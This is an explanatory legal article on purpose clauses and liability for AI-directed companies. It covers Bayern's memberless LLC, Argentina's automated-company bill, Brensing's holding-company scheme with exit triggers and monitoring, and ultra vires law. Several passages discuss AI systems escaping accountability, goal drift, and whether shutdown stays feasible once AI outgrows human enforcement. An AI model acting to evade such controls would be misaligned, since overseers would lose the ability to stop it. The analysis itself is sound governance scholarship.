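# Purpose clauses in articles of association as a constraint on AI-directed companies

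## Companies, their founding documents and what it means for an AI to direct one

A purpose clause, or objects clause in older British usage, is a provision in a company's founding documents that states what the company is for or what it may not do. Since the nineteenth century, founders have used such clauses to hold a company to one trade, or to a charitable or public aim, even after they leave. Some authors now propose them for AI-directed companies, in which an AI system makes the operating decisions, whoever is registered as director. Karsten Brensing's 2026 proposal, the most explicit so far, would place such a company under a holding company that people control. There is little direct experience with AI-directed companies, so most of the evidence on how purpose clauses work in practice comes from companies that people run.

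### What a company is

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who set it up, own it or work for it. It can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, and it continues to exist when an owner dies or sells their stake. It is also responsible for its own debts. Its owners have limited liability, which means they ordinarily risk only what they paid in or promised to pay in. If a company with £50,000 in assets owes £200,000, its creditors can ordinarily take only the £50,000. Courts set limited liability aside in narrow cases, mostly where someone has used the company to evade the law.

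A company's owners are its members. In most companies the members hold shares, and lawyers use "member" and "shareholder" almost interchangeably. Members vote at general meetings and appoint and remove the directors. Directors run the business and owe duties to the company, including care, loyalty and obedience to its constitution. In a small company, one person is often both the only member and the only director.

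A UK company's constitution consists mainly of its articles of association, the internal rules that bind the company and its members. These include how directors take decisions, what rights each share carries and, if the founders choose, what the company is for. The memorandum of association used to contain the objects clause, but under the Companies Act 2006 it is only a short statement that the first members wish to form the company. A US corporation has a charter, which it files with a state, and bylaws, which it generally need not file. A US limited liability company (LLC) files only a brief certificate with the state, and its main rules are in an operating agreement, a contract that usually stays private.

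Members, not directors, make the final decision on changes to these documents. UK law requires a special resolution, which needs three quarters of the votes. In Delaware, where many large US corporations are incorporated, the board proposes a change to the charter and the shareholders vote on it. The members of an LLC can write almost any amendment rule into the operating agreement. An AI system that only runs the business therefore cannot change the purpose clause without the votes or influence over whoever holds them.

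Anyone can read a UK company's articles for free on the public register. But the agreement behind a UK limited liability partnership (LLP), a hybrid of company and partnership, need not be public or even in writing (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, 2017). A purpose written into a private agreement may bind the parties, but a customer or regulator has no simple way to find out that it exists.

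### From adviser to sole decision-maker

AI involvement in running a company comes in three grades, and each has its own legal route.

At the lowest grade, the AI system advises and human directors decide, which needs no special legal arrangement. Directors may consult software much as they consult an accountant, and they remain answerable for what they do. Such a company is not yet AI-directed, but the boundary is unclear. A board that approves every recommendation without reading it has handed over the decisions, although the register will not show this.

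At the middle grade, the AI system makes the decisions while the registered director is a human or another company (a corporate director). The director delegates decisions to the system, and Swiss law illustrates the limits of such delegation. The board of a Swiss stock corporation must consist of natural persons (human beings). They cannot delegate certain duties, including supreme oversight of the corporation, but they may delegate management. Bayern and colleagues found no prohibition on letting an autonomous system make management decisions.

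The difficulty is liability. A Swiss director who properly delegates to human managers is liable only for how carefully he selected, instructed and monitored them. Courts might deny this protection to a director who delegated to software, and he would then be liable for the system's decisions as if he had made them himself. A shareholder could promise to cover his losses, and the director might then be content to do nothing and let the system run the company.

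UK law has a similar effect. A private company needs at least one director and a public company at least two, and at least one director of each must be a natural person. A corporate director could therefore serve alongside a human but not replace them. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015, but it had not come into force when Bayern and colleagues wrote. German law allows only natural persons to direct a GmbH, the German private limited company. These rules ensure that a human is registered as a director, but not that this person makes any decisions.

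At the highest grade, no human holds any office in the company. Most company statutes prevent this through the rules just described, so lawyers who think such a company is possible have looked to more flexible legal forms.

### The company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that US law already offers a way. His method, as he and his co-authors restate it, has five steps:

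1. One person forms an LLC with herself as its only member and files the paperwork with the state.
2. She enters into an operating agreement that governs the company's conduct.
3. The agreement provides that the LLC will act as an autonomous system determines, subject to any conditions she adds.
4. She transfers the system's physical equipment to the LLC.
5. She withdraws, and the LLC has no members left.

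The LLC that remains is potentially a perpetual legal person that needs no further human involvement to keep its status. It could own property, make contracts and go to court, if necessary through an agent. The third step matters most. It relies on what Bayern and colleagues call the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle, which holds that an operating agreement can adopt the state or actions of any physical system as the acts of the legal entity. Courts then don't have to decide whether software can be a person or have intentions, because the LLC is the person and the agreement ties its conduct to the software.

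Their first example is a cloud-storage service that takes payment online, rents capacity from larger providers and handles its customers automatically. Their second is a perpetual digital archive whose founder does not trust future trustees to keep to the mission, and so entrusts the money to software instead. The archive example is about binding an organisation to its purpose, though they do not describe it that way.

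The fifth step is the fragile one because it rests on the wording of flexible statutes, and a legislature could close the loophole by amending a sentence. Bayern and colleagues concede that state LLC statutes often do not permit or envision an entity of this type. They point to New York, whose statute refers to a memberless period of 180 days but accepts any other period the operating agreement provides.

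The founder can write any limit she likes into a purpose clause in the operating agreement. After she withdraws, the company has no members who could vote to remove that limit, but also none who could notice a breach or complain about it.

Other countries are more restrictive. German scholars have debated the memberless GmbH since 1915, because a company can lose its last member by accident, for example when it inherits its own shares. The prevailing view is that such a company may exist only for a transitional period before dissolution. A main objection to permanent memberless companies has been that they lack a body able to take decisions, and Bayern and colleagues observe that a capable AI system would weaken that objection. The company would still need a human director. Swiss law is stricter about stock corporations. A corporation may not own all its own shares, because it cannot vote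 them, which would leave nobody to vote at the annual meeting.

The UK limited liability partnership (LLP) is more promising. Two companies can form an LLP and agree to treat an AI system's acts as the partnership's own. The member companies would keep a few statutory tasks, such as authenticating accounts, but could otherwise withdraw from daily business. If they are UK companies, each still needs a human director, so the arrangement still requires humans one level above the LLP.

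The Swiss foundation comes closest to an AI-run body with a binding purpose. By definition, it has no members. Its objects clause must state its purpose, and the authorities may require the clause to specify what the AI system will do. A foundation whose system ran only for its own sake might fail because it had no beneficiaries, whereas the storage service and the archive would both have them. Humans must still supervise the foundation. Its board of trustees must consist of natural persons, the government expects at least three of them, and a public authority oversees the foundation permanently. US law applies no comparable test to an LLC's purpose.

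In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the American law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's legal reading and extended it, arguing that algorithms could lawfully control most types of legal entity in most countries. But he objected that such entities would escape accountability, since a legal identity lets an algorithm trade and accumulate wealth while concealing that no human is in control. He expected these entities to do best in crime and other antisocial business, where having no human controller to punish is an advantage. He thought regulation would struggle to catch up, because governments often do not know who controls the entities they register, and because an entity can avoid one jurisdiction's rules by moving to another that competes for its fees.

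The forecast about crime is speculative. The point about concealment is harder to dismiss and applies well beyond memberless entities. A regulator who cannot tell that an AI system is in charge has no reason to ask what limits bind it.

### Argentina's automated company

Argentina may become the first country with a statutory category for AI-directed companies. According to the business daily El Cronista, its existing law has no concept of a company without persons, whether human beings or legal persons that humans represent. In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the general companies law of 1972. Milei advertised it as the charter of "non-human corporations", but the draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is more modest.

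Article 14 of the draft defines an automated company as one that pursues its object through autonomous algorithmic systems or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the same definition from the bill the government filed in the Senate. Such a company must declare its automation in its statutes (the Argentine counterpart of articles) and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. These requirements would partly address LoPucki's worry about concealment. The company is liable with its own assets for the damage its systems cause.

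The definition depends on a firm's staffing, not on how far an AI directs it. A firm whose human board makes every decision could qualify if machines did all the work. Diego Duprat, a law professor who co-wrote the bill, gave CNA the example of supermarkets without cashiers. A firm that let an AI system decide everything but needed ten warehouse workers would apparently not qualify.

Press accounts disagree about which humans the bill still requires, and the bill's text resolves only part of the disagreement. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reported that a company could exist with no shareholders at all. The draft suggests otherwise, since Article 1 describes a company as one or more persons who commit to contribute to it, and Article 10 requires the statutes to identify each member. A member can be another company, and one single-member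 company may own another, but software does not count as a person.

The sources disagree on whether administrators must be human. CNA, drawing on corporate attorneys, reported that an automated company must have a human administrator, who must still supervise the outcome when AI makes decisions. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the original text allowed boards made up of AI agents. Article 232 gives a stock corporation a board of one or more "members" and does not say that they must be human. Article 257, on the simplified stock company, refers to "human persons", but only as legal representatives, who follow the instructions of the administrative body and need not belong to it. This gives the researchers' reading some support, because the drafters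 specified humans for the representatives who sign for the company but not for the board that makes its decisions. It is not conclusive, since the bill's general rules on administrators also apply to boards.

The text is firmer on the bill's other novelty, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). A DAO's rules run, at least in part, as a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Its governance rules may be in the founding instrument or in the program, so part of its constitution can be code. A company that uses the technology only as a tool does not qualify. Article 260 requires human administrators, whose appointment and removal must be publicly registered. A promoter must sign the founding instrument and, as The Next Web noted, has unlimited liability for obligations at formation. Where money-laundering rules apply, the DAO also needs a human compliance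 officer.

The bill makes a stated purpose optional. Under Article 10, a company's object may be broad and may combine unrelated activities, and a company that states no object may do anything lawful. Founders may still bind an automated company to a purpose, and the public could read the purpose clause free of charge in the company's digital file.

Historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human opens the liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Harari's objection applies to the text, but Suleyman's only partly applies, because the text gives legal personality to the company and not to the AI system. Milei replied that a defined legal category would make such businesses easier to regulate. La Nación's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y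 defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* reported that Milei's deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, told senators that liability would be the same as for any stock corporation. That is a fair description of Article 14, but it does not answer the critics, because an ordinary corporation's managers also fear lawsuits and prosecution, and an AI system does not.

Pablo Serdán, a lawyer who specialises in AI and corporate power, asked how a court can establish intent or fault when an algorithm took the decision. Pessarini reported his view for the news agency EFE in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, along with AI specialist Maximiliano Firtman's complaint that the bill omits the safeguards in Emiliano Kargieman's academic paper, on which the government drew. The bill partly addresses Serdán's concern. Article 3 lets a court hold a company's members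 or controllers liable, without proof of fraudulent intent, when someone uses the company to break the law or frustrate the rights of others. But the human representative of a simplified company is liable only for intentional harm, abuse of powers, or breach of the law, the statutes or instructions, so a representative who faithfully signs what an AI system has decided may well not be liable.

The government's bill has moved slowly and was still in committee on 27 September 2026. The Senate's General Legislation Committee opened its hearings on 24 June and closed the first session without a report, according to El Litoral's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. Debate resumed in August after a pause (Ybarra 2026, *Senado*). At a hearing on 19 August, Duprat defended the text, the lawyer Eduardo Favier Dubois asked the Senate to reject it, and provincial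 registrars protested that it encroached on provincial powers, according to El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*. The same month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced changes that would require responsible humans in automated companies, so the point on which the press accounts conflict may not remain in the final law. A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, would require at least one human person in every company structure.

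## Proposals to bind an AI-directed company to a written purpose

Argentina's bill would let founders register an automated company without stating its purpose. Karsten Brensing, a behavioural biologist who founded the AGI Rights Project, wants a written purpose to be one of the main controls on such a company, and he thinks existing company law is enough to set this up.

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, starts from responsibility gaps, cases in which an AI system does something with serious legal consequences and nobody can clearly attribute the act to the developer, the operator or the user. The usual answer is to hold one of them responsible anyway. Brensing accepts this as long as humans really control the system, even indirectly. But he argues that once a system sets its own intermediate goals and plans over long periods, the person the law holds responsible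 may have had no real part in the decision.

Brensing would attach an AI system's actions to a company, an arrangement he calls proxy agency. The company is the legal person, and the AI system directs its operations. The system itself would not become a legal person, a status no AI system has yet, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

Brensing lists eleven observable markers that a system is autonomous enough to need this treatment, including persistent memory, correcting its own errors and building its own tools. None requires consciousness. The three that matter most to him are that the system pursues goals without step-by-step instruction, that it plans far ahead, and that its actions have real consequences that no single human directly causes. These markers track autonomy much better than the Argentine definition, which depends on staffing. But he does not say how many of them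 a system must show, or who would decide.

### The holding company and the operating company

Brensing's proposal has two tiers, a holding company and an operating company. The holding company owns the operating company and serves as its corporate director. It can veto the operating company's decisions and shut it down, and Brensing assigns it ultimate legal liability. A natural person with fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to act in another's interest, controls the holding company. The operating company is a separate legal person that makes contracts, holds assets and sells services, and the AI system runs its daily business. Brensing favours Cyprus or Malta because, he writes, both accept corporate directors, have established infrastructure for international business and fit within EU rules.

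In an invented case, a company registered in Cyprus sells software to businesses. An AI system writes the software, sets the prices, answers customers and decides which contracts to accept. A holding company controlled by one woman owns all the shares and is the only director. The software company's articles contain Brensing's clauses. The holding company can overrule the AI system on anything and, as the only member, casts every vote on a change to the articles.

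Ultimate liability is the least secure part of this structure. Suppose a software fault costs customers €2 million and the Cyprus company has €300,000. Limited liability protects the holding company as shareholder, so the customers could recover the rest only if the holding company had signed a guarantee or a court set that protection aside (piercing the corporate veil).

Brensing relies on veil piercing to answer the objection that his two companies only move responsibility elsewhere and leave the humans insulated. As he describes the doctrine, it applies where someone demonstrably uses the structure to get around legal obligations, so it would not cover an honest company whose software failed. He also argues that injured people would have an obvious defendant and would not have to trace a decision through several developers and suppliers. That advantage depends on whether the defendant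 can pay, and his proposal requires neither insurance nor minimum capital.

### The clauses in the articles

Brensing would write the limits on the Cyprus operating company into its articles as purpose clauses. The most unusual clause would require the company to spend half of its net profit on research, legal initiatives and political advocacy for AI governance and for the potential recognition of artificial entities. The company would keep the other half to expand its capabilities and keep its operations stable.

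The split would leave nothing for a dividend. This stops an owner from draining the company, but the woman who controls the holding company also earns no return for supervising the AI system or for the liability she is supposed to carry. One half of the split can pay for campaigns to give AI systems legal recognition, and the other half enlarges a business that an AI system runs, so people who worry about AI systems gaining influence will probably object to both. Brensing says that his framework takes no position on whether AI systems have moral status, but a company that must fund advocacy for their possible recognition is hard to describe as neutral.

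The articles would also prohibit the company from violating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, taking part in developing or deploying weapons, or acting against the UN Sustainable Development Goals. They would require it to comply with the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The weapons ban describes a line of business that a manager or a judge could recognise. The other items refer to broad documents, most of them addressed to governments, and a software company could argue at length about what they require of it.

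Brensing's clauses restrict how the company behaves and where its money goes, but they leave the choice of business to the founder or the AI system. The company could sell software, translate books or manage property, as long as it obeyed the prohibitions and divided its profit as required.

Brensing would also require the company to publish a quarterly report on its activities and financial flows, document significant decisions and the reasons for them, and have an outside auditor check each year whether it has kept to its purpose-binding (the clauses and the rules meant to enforce them). To support this, Brensing wants cryptographically secured logs of the AI system's inputs, reasoning and actions, time-stamped records of payments and contracts, monitoring software to detect activity outside the stated purpose, and a formal channel for complaints.

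Brensing proposes that anyone who wants to change the purpose-binding must follow a publicly documented procedure, with a justification, a consultation period and an external review. He does not set the length of the consultation, name the reviewer or give the reviewer power to block a change. He expects arbitrary changes to carry "reputational and potential legal costs".

He says all these provisions serve three functions. They constrain opportunism, because the holding company cannot take the operating company's resources without visibly breaking a public commitment. They demonstrate good faith, which he hopes will build trust and reduce political resistance. They also set a precedent, since a record of compliance would show that a company of this kind can work within existing law.

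The opportunist Brensing has in mind here is the human owner. Good faith and precedent concern how outsiders see the experiment. Brensing also lists purpose-binding among the defences against risks from the AI system itself, such as manipulation and goal drift (a gradual change in what the system pursues), but alongside the veto, the exit triggers and continuous monitoring. So even the most explicit proposal available does not rely on the purpose clause alone to constrain the AI system.

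### Exit triggers and the problem of shutting down

The exit triggers are events that suspend the AI system's authority or lead to the end of the company. Brensing sorts them by how quickly the holding company must act.

| Consequence | Events |
|---|---|
| Immediate suspension | Violation of human rights frameworks or criminal law; systematic, unjustified deviation from the purpose-binding; a security breach that compromises stakeholders' data or financial integrity; any prohibited activity |
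| Investigation and possible suspension | Persistent failure to earn enough for both the business and its duties under the purpose clauses; withdrawal of a regulator's approval or of the company's registration; several well-founded complaints that the company does harm; a change in the law that makes the model non-compliant |

After a suspension, the holding company takes direct control. If it then dissolves the operating company, it must publish its reasons and disclose the company's activities, decisions and finances. It must also distribute the remaining assets according to the purpose-binding, so the owner gets nothing on dissolution either. Together with the profit split, this works much like an asset lock, which keeps a company's assets from its owners.

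Brensing calls the immediate triggers automatic, but somebody has to decide that one has occurred. The Cyprus company's own owner and director would be the first to judge whether it had deviated from its purpose "without justification". The loss of company registration is an odd reason to open an investigation, since a company has ordinarily ceased to exist once the registrar strikes it off.

A more serious dispute is whether this structure makes shutdown easier at all. On Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects, Brensing reports that senior AI safety researchers fear legal personhood could make it harder to stop a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with those of the people responsible for it. He calls this the most likely way for his project to fail and says he would revise the framework, or more probably set it aside, if the criticism proved right. He answers that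 the holding company can dissolve the operating company at any time.

His paper does not fully support that answer. It lists arbitrary shutdown as one of the human abuses that the structure should discourage, through damage to reputation, legal exposure and regulatory scrutiny. These consequences would discourage an owner who suspects that the AI system is dangerous but cannot yet prove it just as much as one who wants to close the company on a whim.

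Brensing has some support on the purely legal point. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that US law could require an off switch even for AI systems that it recognised as natural persons with fundamental rights. They distinguish reversible suspension, which stores the system's weights (its learned parameters) and its state, from permanent deletion, which would be harder to justify. If suspending a system with rights is lawful, suspending one that only exercises authority on a company's behalf should be easier to justify. However, suspension under Brensing's triggers ends only that authority, and whether the model keeps running depends on who controls the computers.

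*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) rejects personhood for frontier AI systems as unjustified and disastrous, and recommends control by natural persons. Brensing's company formally meets that condition because a natural person sits at the top. The disagreement is over how long such control would remain meaningful. Brensing concludes that only cooperation stays stable once an AI system grows beyond the reach of unilateral enforcement. Yet the veto, the exit triggers and the power to dissolve the company are all forms of unilateral enforcement. They would work best on systems that humans can still overrule, for which, by his own account, ordinary liability still works reasonably well.

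### How far the pilot has got

In the paper, Brensing writes that an experimental implementation is "currently under development". It would include a Cyprus limited company, both tiers and the clauses described above, and would follow COBIT, a widely used standard for managing and auditing information technology. He says legal templates, including articles and purpose clauses, are publicly available on the project's website.

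On the funding page, he describes the work more modestly, as "Pilot preparation, no incorporation". Over six months, he planned to commission feasibility analyses from lawyers in a country such as Cyprus and to draft articles, purpose clauses, audit protocols and definitions of the exit triggers. He requested about $10,000, including $2,500 for legal counsel. His goal was a structure that someone could register within two weeks once political and financial conditions allowed. He would also identify the AI systems that come closest to his criteria, but only as a hypothetical test. He states that he is not a lawyer, and treats a planned paper with a legal scholar as essential to the next stage.

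The plan on Manifund ends before any company exists. The paper presents some documents as available that the plan treats as future work. The pilot cannot yet show how an AI system, a registrar or a court would treat the clauses.

### Goal-setting as the centre of company law

Brensing offers purpose clauses to founders who want them. Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) argue in *Self-Driving Corporations?* that the law itself will have to deal with company goals once machines replace directors.

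Company managers control other people's money and may use it for themselves. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs, and much of company law, including directors' duties and shareholder votes, aims to limit them. The Oxford law professors Armour and Eidenmüller argue that an algorithm acts in neither good nor bad faith and optimises whatever goal someone has set, which makes disloyalty less of a concern than it is with human managers and the choice of goal far more important.

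Armour and Eidenmüller use the example of German law, which requires the management board of a stock corporation to act in the "best interests of the company". Human directors can work with a phrase that vague because they interpret it case by case. Whoever programs an algorithm to do this must decide how much the share price counts, over what period, which other goals matter, how to measure them and what to do when they conflict. Armour and Eidenmüller expect fierce political argument over those choices, and they doubt that legislators should give algorithms the discretion that human boards enjoy. They ask whether anyone would want a self-driving corporation to run a nuclear power plant mainly to raise its share price in the short term.

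This argument depends on someone stating the goal exactly and the system pursuing exactly that goal. That is plausible for software that maximises a defined quantity, but less so for a language model, which has to interpret instructions written in ordinary prose, rather as a human director does. Goals still deserve attention, but the hope of replacing vague duties with a precise formula looks weaker than it did in 2020.

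Armour and Eidenmüller expected the first self-driving companies to be subsidiaries with narrow functions. The Cyprus company is also a subsidiary, but its remit is wider. Their example is a taxi firm that puts each driverless car into its own company, where an algorithm handles orders and billing as well as driving. The owner gains efficiency and confines the cost of any accident to one small company. After a serious crash, that company may be unable to pay the victims, and no human manager made the decision that harmed them. Armour and Eidenmüller think veil piercing works for abusive schemes but is not an efficient answer to ordinary failures, and this is the gap in Brensing's liability argument.

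One proposal combines a limit on goals with a separate system of compensation. The law would define a corridor of permissible objectives for algorithmically controlled companies. Founders would declare at registration that their company falls within it, and the company would have to stay there for life or face compulsory winding-up and removal from the register. The registrar would not pick out socially acceptable companies case by case, on the grounds that this would create uncertainty and invite arbitrary decisions. The corridor would be a mandatory purpose clause whose outer limits the state sets. However, a founder's declaration is weak evidence of what an AI system will do, and the sanction depends on somebody noticing that the company has left the corridor.

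An algorithm with a permissible goal can still cause damage by acting unlawfully. Armour and Eidenmüller would therefore hold the company strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence. They choose the company because it selects and deploys the algorithm and can usually prevent failures most cheaply. They accept that strict liability may discourage innovation.

Strict liability does not help a victim if the company has no money. Minimum capital rules offer little protection, because the company may have lost the capital by the time anyone makes a claim. Armour and Eidenmüller therefore favour compulsory liability insurance, with minimum cover that could vary by line of business. A company without human directors would have to prove it had this cover before it could register, and insurers would charge safer companies less. The Cyprus company's customers could then claim on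 the policy for at least part of their €2 million, whatever the holding company could pay.

Their main alternative is to make each shareholder liable, without limit and in proportion to their holding, to people the company injures. But owners can conceal their identities through chains of foreign companies, and insurance does not depend on finding them.

### Proposals that rely mainly on liability

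Other authors put less weight on the company's purpose. Emiliano Kargieman, the chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic, wrote the academic work behind the Argentine bill. According to Pessarini's summary, Kargieman's proposal includes oversight bodies, insurance, a jointly liable human committee, and an off switch. Joint liability would let a creditor pursue the committee's members as well as the company, so the members would have a personal reason to supervise the AI system and switch it off in time.

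The committee addresses the complaint that nobody in an automated company fears a lawsuit, but its members might have to pay for decisions they could not understand. The Next Web reported a similar criticism of the Argentine bill, that a promoter's unlimited liability may mean little once the company makes decisions that no person fully understands. Sensible people might also refuse to serve on such a committee, or agree only if insurance covered them, and insurance would weaken the incentive that liability creates.

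Okuno and Okuno (2025) designed a structure that Brensing considers close to his own. It uses the series LLC, a US company form with internal compartments, called series, that can hold assets and owe debts separately. A master company administers the AI model, and each use of the model gets its own series with its own operating agreement. The liabilities of a failed medical service would then not reduce the assets of a translation service that ran on the same model. Brensing describes the aim as containing liability for each use separately. Purpose supports this aim, since each series exists for one use case. Separating liability protects the other services, but it also limits what the failed service's victims can collect.

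The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is the proposal that relies most openly on liability. It would be a company that humans own and through which an AI agent acts. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein propose it in *How to Count AIs* (2026) so that the law can identify AI agents in two ways. Thin identity, as they call it, connects an agent's actions to a human who can answer for them. Thick identity singles out the agent itself, which matters because humans cannot perfectly monitor or control their agents, so punishing the human may be unfair and achieve little.

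An A-corp's owners would risk the value of their stake, and existing legal doctrines could expose them to more. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein defend limited liability as an incentive for people to put their agents into identifiable companies instead of releasing them anonymously. They do not insist on limited liability, however, and they add that it may eventually be prudent to require an A-corp for any capable agent. The design makes it easier to find the responsible company and some of its assets, and it does not depend on telling that company what to do.

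Brensing relies mainly on purpose and human control, while Kargieman, Okuno and Okuno, and the A-corp proposal rely mainly on liability. Armour and Eidenmüller combine the two, with good reason. Liability works only when a harmed person can prove a claim and the defendant can pay. It does little about a company that slowly turns from selling software to buying political influence, because no individual customer has suffered a loss. A purpose clause could forbid that change, but it would not compensate anyone harmed when the software fails.

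Any government that imposed such rules would face competition from others. Armour and Eidenmüller expect countries to attract AI investment with lax company law, at least in the short run. Some legal systems apply the law of the place where a company is actually managed, but a company managed by an algorithm can arrange for that place to be wherever it is registered. Armour and Eidenmüller consider worldwide cooperation unrealistic, and look to the EU, which can bind its members, and to model laws for other countries. Brensing's clauses avoid this difficulty because they are voluntary and need no government's agreement. Because they are voluntary, a founder can also register an AI-directed company without them, in Cyprus or elsewhere.

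## What a purpose clause does in law

Suppose a founder adopts Brensing's clauses, and the articles of the Cyprus software company forbid any involvement in developing or deploying weapons. The AI system then signs a €400,000 contract to supply a weapons maker with image-recognition software, without anyone at the holding company having seen the offer. The effect of the ban depends on whether it limits the company's capacity, its directors' authority or only their duties.

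Capacity is what the company can validly do. If the company has no capacity to supply weapons makers, a contract to supply them is void and neither side can enforce it. Authority is the power of the directors, and of the people they appoint, to commit the company. If a contract was made without authority, the company's members can usually approve it later, because the company had the capacity to make it. Duty concerns only the relationship between the directors and the company. Directors who disregard the clause may have to compensate the company, but the weapons maker can still enforce its contract.

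A clause can lose one of these effects and keep the others. *Ultra Vires and Corporate Capacity in Singapore* tentatively summarises Singapore law as preventing a company from escaping a transaction merely because it lacked the capacity to enter it. The company may still escape if the agent who acted for it had no authority.

### The decline of ultra vires

Victorian courts treated a purpose clause as a limit on a company's legal capacity. The leading case is *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875). The company's memorandum allowed it to make and sell railway carriages and to work as mechanical engineers and general contractors. Its directors took over a concession to build a railway in Belgium and hired Riche to build it. When the company backed out, Riche sued. The House of Lords read "general contractors" as contractors in the engineering trade and concluded that building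 a railway fell outside the company's stated purposes. The contract was therefore ultra vires, or beyond the company's powers, and void. The judges added that even unanimous shareholder approval could not have made it valid.

The rule was meant to protect shareholders, who had invested in a carriage works, and creditors, who had lent to one. Because the memorandum was public, the courts assumed that everyone dealing with the company knew its contents. Limits elsewhere in the constitution had a weaker effect. Rastogi, in *A Comparative Study of the Ultra-Vires Rule in Corporate Law*, explains that members can ordinarily ratify acts beyond the articles or an officer's powers, but not acts beyond the objects in the memorandum.

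Company lawyers responded by listing every business they could think of. Judges at first treated the listed items as powers that served one main object, so drafters added a sentence making each item an independent object. The House of Lords reluctantly accepted this device in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), where a rubber company had underwritten shares in an oil company. In *Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966), the Court of Appeal accepted a clause that allowed any business the directors thought they could usefully combine with the existing one. Such a clause limits very little, because its scope depends on the directors' own opinion.

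The doctrine could still leave creditors unpaid. In *Re Introductions* (1970), a company founded to serve foreign visitors had turned to breeding pigs, and a lender who knew the loan was for that business could not enforce it. In 1945, a British government committee under Lord Cohen had already called the doctrine an illusory protection for shareholders and a pitfall for outsiders. It gave the example of a company that runs taxis without the power to do so. The people who sold it the cabs, and the drivers it hired, might have no legal right to payment. The committee proposed that companies should have the same powers as an individual when dealing with outsiders. The objects would operate only as a contract between the company and its shareholders about what the directors may do.

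The European Community adopted a directive in 1968 protecting outsiders from limits on a company's capacity. Britain enacted a version when it joined, and Parliament made further reforms in 1989 and 2006. These changes also suited the way people now form companies. Bennett and Claassen, in *Taming the Corporate Leviathan*, describe how governments from the seventeenth to the mid-nineteenth century chartered companies for specific public purposes. Today anyone can incorporate, often "for any lawful purpose", and the state regulates the company's activity instead of its charter. A limit on capacity makes less sense when founders choose the purpose themselves and can change it than it did when the state granted a company its powers for one task.

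The old doctrine still applies in some places. In English law, a charitable company's purposes can still affect its contracts with outsiders. An outsider who knows that the company is a charity can hold it to a contract that breaches its purposes only if they gave full value and did not know of the breach. Brensing's company could not easily use this exception, because it must spend part of its profit on political advocacy, and English law does not accept political purposes as charitable. Malaysia has gone further. According to the law firm Skrine's *The Revival of Ultra Vires*, the country's 2016 companies act brought the doctrine back for companies that set out their objects in their constitution. A reform committee had recommended keeping the protection for outsiders, but the legislature did not follow this advice and did not explain why. A government could therefore make purpose clauses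 bind outsiders, but this would bring back the injustices that led other countries to abandon the doctrine.

### The rules now in force

As an EU member, Cyprus has to follow Article 9 of *Directive (EU) 2017/1132* (2017), under which acts of a company's organs, such as its board, bind the company even if they fall outside its objects. The exception is an act beyond the powers that the law itself gives those organs, such as a board decision on something that statute reserves to the members.

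Member states may also provide that a company is not bound by an act outside its objects if it proves that the other party knew this or, in the circumstances, could not have been unaware of it. Publication of the company's documents is not sufficient proof. The directive offers no such option for limits on the powers of the company's organs. Under the article's second paragraph, reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation, a company may never rely on those limits against third parties, even if it has disclosed them. The law therefore treats a limit on the company's objects differently from a limit on its directors' powers, although a founder might use almost the same words for both.

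The UK has left the EU but kept the protection for outsiders. Under section 31 of the Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles restrict them. Even if they do, section 39 prevents anyone from challenging a contract on the ground that the company lacked capacity. Section 40 protects outsiders who deal with the company in good faith by treating the directors' authority to bind it, or to authorise others to do so, as free of any limit in its constitution. Outsiders need not check for such limits, and the law presumes good faith unless someone proves otherwise. Knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers does not by itself amount to bad faith, so an outsider who has read the clause is better protected in the UK than the directive requires.

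Section 171 of the *Companies Act 2006* still requires directors to act in accordance with the company's constitution. The official notes to the Act explain that it omits parts of the older capacity rules partly because directors now have this specific duty. A member can also ask a court to restrain an act beyond the directors' powers, but only until the company has a legal obligation to perform it. The company can usually cancel a contract that exceeds those powers if the other party is a director of the company or of its holding company, or has close ties to one.

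Delaware law has a similar effect but gives courts more discretion. Under section 124 of its General Corporation Law, an act is not invalid merely because the corporation lacked the capacity or power to do it. Lack of power can still be raised in three kinds of proceeding. A stockholder can sue to stop the act, the corporation can claim its loss from the responsible directors or officers, and the state's attorney general can seek to dissolve the corporation or stop its unauthorised business. In a stockholder's suit, the court may set aside a contract the corporation has signed if all parties to the contract are also parties to the suit and the court considers this fair. It may award them compensation for their losses, but not for the profits they expected.

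### Why the choice of document matters in Cyprus

Brensing puts his purpose clauses in the articles of association. A restriction of objects belongs there in the UK, but Cyprus still divides a company's constitution between two documents. Section 4 of its Companies Law (chapter 113) requires every company to state its objects in the memorandum (Office of the Law Commissioner, *The Companies Law*, 2012, official English translation with amendments up to 2014). The registrar's current guidance, *Memorandum & Articles of Association* (Department of Registrar of Companies and Intellectual Property), still lists the objects in the memorandum and describes the articles as the rules for running the company. Malta, Brensing's other candidate, also requires the objects in the memorandum (Cardona, 2024, *The 'ultra vires' doctrine and the drafting of an objects clause*).

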